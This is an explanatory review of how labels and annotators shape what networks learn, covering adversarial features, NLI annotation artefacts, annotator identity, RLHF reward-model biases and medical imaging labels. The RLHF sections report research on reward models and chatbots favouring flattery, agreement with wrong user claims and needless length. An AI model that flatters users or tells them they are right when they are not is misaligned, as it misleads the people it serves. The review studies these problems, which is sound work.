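*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common each kind is. For each network under attack, the researchers trained four more that differed only in their seeds. They measured how much an alteration changed the average output of these four, and divided this by the typical difference in that output between natural images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the alteration changes the output as much as swapping the picture for one of the other class. A score near 0 suggests a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. The table shows results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

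| Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks thus mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly imitate features that several networks share. The two kinds also respond differently to random changes in the image. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured examples made by Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the correct answer in about 86% of cases. With ordinary adversarial examples, it kept its wrong answer 95% of the time.

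Because all five networks had the same architecture and training, the score would wrongly count any quirk that this architecture always develops as a feature of the data. But Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiments. Ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the next class as the target, close to the original results, while the bugs gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

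### Whether the patterns survive without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training. They rebuilt images with ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained new networks on them without labels, by contrastive learning, by predicting hidden parts of an image, or by removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after the same training on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and supervised learning was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

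Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. That description is reasonable, but the patterns may still predict the labels. The visible content of the non-robust images is unrelated to their labels. A network that learns without labels is unlikely to represent a faint pattern when a cat fills the picture, and a linear classifier can't recover a pattern that the network did not represent.

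The result suggests that labels are part of the reason networks learn these particular patterns, but not that removing labels would leave only features people recognise. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the three kinds of self-supervised network, and these did not carry over to other kinds of training either, so each method seems to produce its own fragile features.

Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between different supervised architectures, but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and a contrastive one. These two models also had different loss functions, so human labels may not be the cause of the poor transfer. Supervised training on machine-derived categories would help to test whether they are.

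### The assumption behind adversarial training

Instead of the average loss on the training images, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each image:

E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

This formula extends the label given to one image to every image that an allowed change can produce. People extend the label this way because such changes would not alter their own judgement, although nothing in the labelled data justifies it. They also decide how to measure a change and how large it may be. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a human prior, an assumption that people impose on learning in addition to the data.

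In the example with two numbers, adversarial training would leave only the visible shape. Accuracy on normal images would fall from 95% to 90%, but an attack could not lower it further. Ilyas and colleagues worked out a less extreme case in which the images of each class follow a normal distribution. An ordinary classifier weights each direction by μ/σ², where μ is proportional to the difference between the classes and σ² is the variance, so a faint but consistent direction can receive a large weight. Adversarial training replaces σ² with

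σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ approaches zero as the allowed change does. If 1/λ is 0.01, a variance of 1 becomes 1.02, while a variance of 0.0001 becomes 0.011. The weight on the faint direction falls by a factor of about 110, and the weight on the other hardly changes.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports that image datasets contain low-magnitude directions that help ordinary classifiers but that robust ones cannot use. It also describes a case where an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but a robust one exists and takes exponentially more data to learn. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses a model in which robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense. It proves that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features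 and suppresses the non-robust ones.

On medical images of tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 88.6% to 76.1%. But it raised average accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% when Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in other ways. Robust features did better under such changes on four of the five datasets.

Adversarial training also brings a network's features closer to what people see. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, started with random pixels and adjusted them until a network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a chosen photograph. People then judged whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original random pixels. They chose the photograph 5% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 99.5%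 of the time for an adversarially trained one. Both networks learned from the same category labels, so the labels can't explain the difference.

Architecture also mattered. On CIFAR-10, people chose the photograph 96% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 but only 39% for a VGG16. Networks could also do well without labels. During much of training, a contrastive network that also learned from adversarially altered images outperformed the best supervised network on an automated version of the test. But the match with human vision is incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that produce the same activity as the photograph but look as different from it as possible, they succeeded for almost every network.

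Building the assumption into the images works less well than building it into the training method. When Li and colleagues used a stronger attack on a network trained on images rebuilt with robust features, its accuracy fell to about 12%. In a similar test by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks were not bugs, so they suspect that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which a network learns again in ordinary training.

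### Are the networks making mistakes?

People may not be completely blind to the cues behind these errors. Buckner cites an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) in which altered pictures, such as a cat that a network classified as a dog, also misled people who had little time to look. In another, by Zhou and Firestone (2019), people saw adversarial images, many of them apparently meaningless, and guessed which label a computer would give. They did better than chance on most of the images. But people can guess a computer's label without seeing the object themselves, and meaningless images contain plainly visible patterns. The experiments suggest that people are weakly sensitive to some of the cues networks use, but not that people normally recognise things by them.

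Buckner also doubts that all of the networks' answers are errors, and compares the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "green" and "grue" equally well, yet people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors. This explains why people prefer some features to others, but it doesn't show that the features they miss are poor guides to new cases, and the non-robust features do predict the labels of new photographs.

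But a feature can predict well and still be an artefact. Buckner's examples include lens flare, which can help prediction even though it comes from the camera rather than the scene. A network that used traces left by the camera to tell pets from wild animals would have the same problem. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can decide which invisible features to trust.

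Whether a pattern that people cannot see is good evidence also depends on what the label means. In photographs labelled by people, "panda" means the animal that people would recognise, so calling a panda a "gibbon" is wrong, however well a faint pattern in the image predicts gibbons in other photographs. When a network predicts how a protein folds, the correct answer is a physical structure, so a pattern that no person can see could be good evidence.

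## What labels carry over from the people who supply them

A label records what a person decided about an example, and the decision depends partly on who that person was. Write P(y | x, a) for the probability that annotator a gives the label y to the example x. A network that sees only examples and labels can at best learn the average over annotators:

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) P(y | x, a)

Here P(a | x) is the probability that annotator a supplied the label, given the example. A habit that most annotators share becomes part of this average. A habit unique to one annotator can also help a network predict labels if the example contains clues that identify the annotator. Photographs from the web seldom contain such clues, but in many text datasets the annotators wrote the examples themselves, so their writing may identify them.

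### Predicting the label from half of the example

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether, if one sentence (the premise) is true, another (the hypothesis) is definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or possibly true ("neutral"). For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), paid workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. They therefore started from the label and wrote an example to fit it.

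In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only its words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine how it relates to the other sentence, so the classifier must have learned how workers write when they have a particular label in mind.

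The team calls such traces annotation artefacts. These include words such as "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which appear in few sentences but usually mark a contradiction. Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" is another sign of a contradiction, probably because so many captions describe dogs. To write an entailed sentence, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral one, they tended to add a purpose or an adjective, which made neutral sentences longer. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (roughly, words) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

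Some of these habits may have started with whoever wrote the instructions. Workers saw an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral sentence gave the dogs a stick to catch, and the contradiction put them on a couch.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether more capable networks depend on these artefacts by dividing the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three networks that read both sentences was right on 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% of the hard ones. They conclude that such networks rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons, and the researchers did not alter the hypotheses to see whether the predictions changed.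 The networks must also have used the premise to do as well as they did on the hard pairs.

As with the waterbirds, correcting labels would not help, because an artefact doesn't make any label wrong. Deleting examples doesn't work well either, because if someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

Other datasets have the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that a separate group found hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten inference datasets. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a benchmark whose writers tried to fool an existing network. But in its later rounds, a network that read both sentences did little better, because the test pairs were difficult.

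A recent check suggests that the task itself, rather than hurried workers, causes the artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to three language models instead of people. A classifier given only the models' hypotheses was right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written sentences. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's sentences, usually as a contradiction. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so careless labelling did not cause the artefacts.

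A classifier trained on the human-written sentences correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's. The language models had learned from human text, possibly including SNLI, but their sentences shared few words with those people had written for the same captions, so the models were not simply copying. Asking for a sentence that fits a label seems to produce words that give the label away, whether a person or a model writes it. The models also reproduced some of the stereotypes in SNLI, such as associating men with violence and physical activity.

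### Recognising who wrote the example

Artefacts of this kind come from habits that many workers share, but an individual's habits could also help a network predict labels. Suppose two workers wrote the same number of sentences containing "not". The first used the word only in contradictions, and the second used it equally often under all three labels. A network should then give "contradiction" a probability of 67% for a sentence containing "not". If the network can also tell from the style that the first worker wrote the sentence, the probability should rise to 100%.

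In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for this effect in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. In all three, a few workers wrote most of the examples. The network was BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (Geva et al., 2019) added the annotator's identity to the model's input. This improved accuracy on every dataset tested, though the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. The paper also trained BERT to identify who wrote an example from its text. For the five annotators who wrote the most CommonsenseQA examples, BERT's F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On MultiNLI, the scores stayed below 0.5.

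The third experiment tested BERT on examples written by annotators whose work was not in its training data. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held out five different groups of five less productive annotators and compared BERT's accuracy on each group's examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity | Change on unseen annotators, in points |
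|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Only OpenBookQA shows a clear drop in accuracy for every group of annotators. Such a drop might also occur because the unfamiliar annotators wrote harder questions. To check this, the study took the most productive annotators one at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of each person's examples from the test set to the training set, keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were just harder, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest of that person's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, while on MultiNLI it hardly changed.

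This is good evidence that BERT had learned something specific to each writer, which may have been their style or the subjects they repeatedly asked about. Either way, a test set written by the same people overestimates how well the network will do on questions from new writers. The risk is greatest when the dataset is small and only a few people wrote it.

Geva and colleagues recommended that annotators in the test set not appear in the training set. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition on modelling annotators, acknowledges that all of the test annotators had also appeared in training, so the competition did not measure how well systems handle new annotators.

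Annotators can also pass on their biases when they only judge text that others wrote. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes a case in which annotators often marked non-toxic tweets in African American English as toxic. Networks trained on these labels then flagged a disproportionate share of posts by Black authors. These annotators shared a bias, so collecting more labels from similar people would not have removed it.

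In other cases the annotators differ. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used 59,235 sentences that 1,481 people had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, with about 40% disagreement. Giving BERT demographic details about the annotator, such as age and the region where they grew up, made its predictions substantially more accurate. The "sentiment" the network learned therefore depended partly on who the raters were.

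### How a reward model learns from choices

Chatbot developers use another kind of label, which records a person's choice between two answers to the same question. They train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person chooses the first is

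P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice.

Suppose someone asks whether cold weather causes colds, and the reward model gives a long answer a score of 1.2 and a short one a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 means the predicted probability that a person chooses the long answer is 0.69. If the annotator chooses the long answer, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chooses the short one, the loss is 1.17, and training raises the short answer's score and lowers the long one's. The correction is also larger in this case, because the gradient for each score is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.69 here and 0.31 when the annotator chooses the long answer.

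The label doesn't record whether the annotator chose the short answer because it was more accurate, easier to read or just shorter, so the gradient strengthens every feature that distinguishes it from the long one. Any feature the two answers share cancels out in the difference between their scores, r₁ − r₂. The people who decide how to generate the answers therefore also decide what annotators can teach, much as the people who collect photographs do for image classifiers.

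A weak preference can have a large effect in the second stage. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the longer answer should score higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. This advantage is small but consistent, so a chatbot trained to raise its score will tend to give longer answers all the time, rather than 55% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

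### Tastes that people have and cues that models exaggerate

To separate people's tastes from a reward model's errors, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in only one property. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) made such pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to add a property, then rewrite the result to remove it. They tested five properties, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models. The table shows how often the human majority and the reward models favoured the version with more of the property.

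| Property | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| List format | about the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly less than people |
| Greater length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Technical jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People really do like lists. For length and jargon, though, the models often gave the higher score to a version that most people rejected. Turning a score into a yes-or-no choice exaggerates even an accurate model's preferences, as in the 55% example, but it does so in the direction of the majority, so it can't explain why the models favoured long and technical answers more often than people did.

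The reward models probably learned to prefer jargon from their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, such as accuracy. Annotators would then choose those answers for their accuracy, and the reward model would learn to use jargon as a shortcut. The preference for long answers is harder to explain this way, because length was related to people's choices in much the same way in the training data as in the experiment. That preference may come partly from the language models that developers started from.

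Adding labelled examples can weaken such a cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on up to 1,000 pairs of answers in which the losing answer had been given more of one property. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, the fifth property. It fell by only 3 points for length, which could be chance.

Annotators' preferences also depend on the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes prompts for which annotators favour the longer answer. Methods that made reward models less sensitive to length more than doubled the models' failure rate on these prompts.

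Experiments of this kind can only test properties that researchers think of in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets without such a list. They turned each answer into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder to express these differences through 32 features, about four of them active for each pair. A language model then described each feature in words. These are features of the answers, found without looking inside any reward model. To estimate how much a feature z influences people's choices, they fitted

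P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in length, so that β does not simply measure a preference for longer answers.

In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, answers with headings, lists and bold type were 19 percentage points more likely to win, with length held constant. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, answers written in paragraphs rather than bullet points were 48 points less likely to win. These are correlations, and well-formatted answers might be better in other ways, but the results agree with the rewriting experiment, which changed the format directly. However, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives an answer the same score for everyone would learn the majority's preference and apply it to this minority too.

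Some of the correlations are misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that in most of them sustainability had nothing to do with the question. The annotators were rejecting irrelevant material, but a reward model could learn to lower the score of any answer that mentions the environment.

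Other correlations reflect choices that developers may not want to reproduce. LMArena's users strongly disliked refusals, even when the alternative was a toxic answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 answer pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Changing only these labels raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and did not significantly lower its other scores.

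### Agreement with the user

Many people suspect that chatbots flatter their users because annotators reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery. They used a language model to judge whether each user claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, its judgements matched those of most human raters 92% of the time.

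The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is a dataset of choices made by paid workers, and Chatbot Arena is an earlier name for LMArena.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

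In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, so people's preference for agreement is weak overall. This fits the 50% result in the rewriting experiment. Much of the preference is for agreement with claims that deserve it, though the large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is an exception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter. Arena users pick a favourite answer, while the Community Alignment annotators took part in a study of values and may have judged the answers with values in mind.

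Even when raters choose appropriately, a reward model can learn to favour agreement without checking whether the user is right, because agreement predicts the label if most users in the dataset are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that, when optimisation is weak, a single statistic of the raters' bias determines whether the learned reward favours agreement and whether training then makes the chatbot more agreeable.

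Reward models sometimes favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which a reward model had favoured the correct answer and added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong one. The reward model switched to the wrong answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. This wide range suggests that the annotators' taste is not the only cause.

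Replacing the annotators with a language model does not solve the problem either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers according to the principles Anthropic publishes for its model Claude. These principles discourage flattery, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still scored flattering answers higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial language models, asked to judge the pairs directly, chose the more agreeable version 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

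### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

In all these cases a person read the example and judged it. For medical images, researchers can compare those judgments with labels based on what happened to the patient, which hospitals and long-term studies also record.

Researchers used knee X-rays to investigate why Black patients in the United States report more pain from osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. Radiologists usually measure its severity with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients have more pain than other patients with the same grade. This could mean that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or that the grade misses something inside the knee. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the grade decades ago in white British populations.

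The data came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person filled in a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, which gave each knee a score from 0 (worst) to 100. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on data from 2,877 of these people to predict the score from the X-ray, and tested it on the other 1,295.

To measure how much of the racial gap a severity score explains, they fitted

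pain score = α + β · group + γ · severity

to the test patients. Without the severity term, β is simply the average gap between the groups. If β shrinks when the term is added, severity accounts for that part of the gap. The researchers did the same for patients with a household income below $50,000 and for patients without a college degree.

| Gap in pain score | No severity measure | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network |
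|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

For race, the 95% confidence intervals are 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. The grade therefore leaves out information in the X-rays about the extra pain.

Several checks suggest that the network did not produce this result only by recognising Black patients from their X-rays and predicting more pain for all of them, which would not require it to detect any damage. The network's score still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education, though its coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did, both among Black patients and among the other patients. When the researchers trained the network on data from four of the five study sites and tested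 it on the fifth, its score explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade.

The network's predictions differed from the radiologists' grade in more than precision. When the researchers rounded the predictions to five levels, they explained about as much as before but matched the radiologists' grade for only 49% of knees. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint, accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for all 19 did not weaken the link between the predictions and pain.

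The comparison changes more than the labels. It sets a network's predictions against radiologists' grades, so both the target and the reader of the X-ray differ. Isolating the effect of the labels would require a second network, trained on the same images to predict only the grade. The researchers did train one to check their method, and it reproduced the radiologists' grades closely (R² = 0.87). It would probably have explained little more of the gap than the grades do, but they do not report how much it explained.

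The pain network was not free of expert labels either. It started from weights trained on ImageNet, and its loss included a second term:

loss = (pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σⱼ (featureⱼ − predicted featureⱼ)²

where the features are the grade and the 18 others. The researchers added this term to guide the network towards medically meaningful features. Their result therefore concerns what patients' reports add to expert labels, and doesn't show that a network could do without the experts.

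The choice of patients in the training set also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. All of these networks learned from the same kind of label, so even with a good label, the training data needs to include the people the label is supposed to describe.

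Pain scores are also human reports, and people may describe the same pain differently. But the patients were reporting how their knees felt, so the label did not depend on which signs a radiologist had learned to look for in an X-ray. Pain is hard to predict from an X-ray, though, because much of what causes it does not show up there. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers could not determine which features the network used beyond the ones that radiologists score, so nobody knows whether a radiologist could learn to see them.

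### Facts that experts cannot read from the image

A patient's sex is recorded without anyone judging the image. Networks trained on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, can predict it with high accuracy, although eye specialists know of no visible sign of it in these photographs. Networks can also predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't. This is why the checks in the knee study were necessary.

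No expert could have supplied these labels from the images, and the features that predict them might have gone unnoticed if researchers had trained networks only on expert readings. A network trained on expert grades may still represent such features, since labels set only a minimum for what it has to retain, but the loss doesn't reward it for using them. Expert labels also limit testing, because if a network detects real damage that the radiologists' grade misses, the detection counts as an error.

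A network can still predict a recorded fact, such as a patient's sex, for the wrong reason. If one clinic treats mostly women, the network may rely on traces that the clinic's camera leaves in its images. Testing the network on data from a site not used in training, as in the knee study, guards against this kind of shortcut, whether the label comes from an expert, a patient or a form.

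## Annotations that say more than a category name

The label "cat" does not record whether the annotator hesitated between a cat and a dog, that cats are more like dogs than like trucks, or which parts of the photograph, such as the ears, led the annotator to choose it. Researchers can collect this information as votes, similarity judgements or marked regions and add it to the loss. It might make a network rely on different features, but it might also just rearrange the features the network already has or make its answers less confident. It could also help simply because it is more detailed than a label, so researchers need to compare it with equally detailed targets that no person supplied.

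### Ten votes on one photograph

Suppose ten people look at a blurry photograph. Seven call it a cat and three call it a dog. The majority label is "cat", while the soft label assigns 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog". With either label, the error at the network's output is the prediction minus the label.

| Class | Prediction | Error with the majority label | Error with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
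| cat | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| dog | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| truck | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The majority label pushes the probability of "cat" further towards 1. The soft label lowers it and raises the probability of "dog".

The difference also affects the hidden layers. For example, a unit that responds to long snouts might have output weights of 0.5 to "dog", 0.2 to "cat" and 0 to "truck". With the majority label, its gradient is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.2 × (−0.10) = 0.02, so training makes the unit slightly less active on this photograph. With the soft label, the gradient is −0.07, so training makes it more active. Training on the votes can therefore preserve a response to something dog-like in a cat that training on a single label would weaken.

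Training on one randomly chosen vote at a time has the same effect on average. For "cat", the average error is 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.20, as in the table. So a network trained on single votes can still learn that people disagree, as long as nobody discards the minority votes first.

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would vote. If 70% of people would say "cat", the share among ten voters has a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.06 among 51. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) proposes asking each annotator for a soft label. Someone who would vote "cat" can then also report a 30% chance that the animal is a dog.

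### What the votes changed

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 votes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 for each image. Participants saw each picture surrounded by the ten class names and clicked on one name. The pictures' low resolution made disagreement more likely, because people seldom disagree about sharp pictures of such different things. Even so, about 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

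The team trained eight convolutional architectures on this dataset, CIFAR-10H, using either the votes or the ordinary labels. They tested the networks on other CIFAR-10 photographs and on a harder set from ImageNet, which included zebras labeled "horse". The table shows averages over the eight architectures, with the loss measured against the ordinary labels.

| Test photographs | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, votes | Loss, ordinary labels | Loss, votes |
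|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Harder ImageNet set | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on votes changed how confident the networks were more than it changed what they could recognise. The loss improved much more than the accuracy, largely because the loss penalises confident mistakes. Networks trained on votes were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

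Another experiment tested whether the votes had to come from people. Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on the usual CIFAR-10 training set, then continued training with different kinds of target. One alternative, called mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, which gives soft labels without any human disagreement. Another gives every image in a class the average votes for that class. Each cell below shows two losses, and lower is better for both. The first is measured against human votes on held-out images, and the second against ordinary labels on a separate set of new photographs.

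| Targets | VGG | ResNet (pre-activation) | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.43 |
| Average votes for the class | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.42 |
| Votes for the image | 0.34 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.40 |
| One random vote at a time | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.40 |

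Training on each image's own votes was clearly the best way to predict how people vote on other images, so those votes contain information that mixup does not supply. The case for human votes is weaker on new photographs, where mixup achieved about half of the improvement for VGG and most of it for DenseNet, and did better than the vote-based soft labels for ResNet. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discouraging excessive confidence, which doesn't require annotators.

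Training on votes also did not stop the networks from relying on patterns too faint for people to see. After a simple one-step attack on the images, accuracy was higher with votes than with ordinary labels for five of the eight architectures, by up to 12 percentage points, and the loss was roughly half as large for most of them. But a stronger attack, which adjusted the images repeatedly, reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on ordinary labels and 1% for those trained on votes.

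### Human mistakes and random mistakes

Datasets often keep only one person's label for each example, and some of those labels are wrong. Researchers usually simulate such errors by changing labels at random. A more careful method uses a transition matrix, which lists how often people mistake each class for every other class. If people label 5% of deer images "horse", the simulation gives that label to a random 5% of deer images.

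*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) compares human and synthetic label errors on CIFAR-10N, which has new labels from 747 workers for the CIFAR-10 training images. When one worker's answer is used for each image, 17% to 18% of the labels are wrong. Networks trained on these labels do up to 6% worse than networks trained on synthetic errors with the same transition matrix. Both sets of labels have the same number and type of mistakes, so the difference must come from which images people get wrong.

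To find out how networks learn the mistakes, Lim, Larson and Leach trained 1,500 networks, each without a random part of the data. For each label they estimated

memorisation = P(network gives the label | example included) − P(network gives the label | example left out)

A low score can mean that both probabilities are low and the network never learns the label. It can also mean that both are high, because the network has learned a pattern from other examples and would give the image that label anyway. Many synthetic errors fell into the first group. More of the human errors fell into the second, with both probabilities above 0.6.

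These learned errors formed clusters of similar pictures. In one cluster of deer, the wrong label was often "horse", and some of the animals look like moose. People had probably made the same mistake on similar pictures, so the network could learn "horse" from features those pictures share. Here the labels changed which features the network associated with a class. The synthetic errors are a good control because they have the same class statistics.

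A program can also produce such errors. Lim and colleagues wrote one that mislabels small clusters of similar images. With 35% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, existing methods for training on unreliable labels were 4.5 to 9.0 points less accurate with these errors than with errors placed near the boundary between classes. The consistency of errors among similar images therefore seems to matter more than whether a person made them.

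### The odd-one-out task

People can also compare images instead of voting on one at a time. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. If the pictures show a cat, a dog and a truck, picking the truck implies that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, less than a CIFAR-10 label, but it can relate objects from different categories.

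Mehta and Bonner measured alignment with the largest collection of such answers, which is based on a set of object pictures called THINGS. The collection covers less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triples. People often disagree, so even an ideal predictor would match only about 67% of the answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

A network can do the same task without further training. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are its representations of the pictures, the similarity of two pictures is s₁₂ = x₁ · x₂, and the probability that they form the closest pair is

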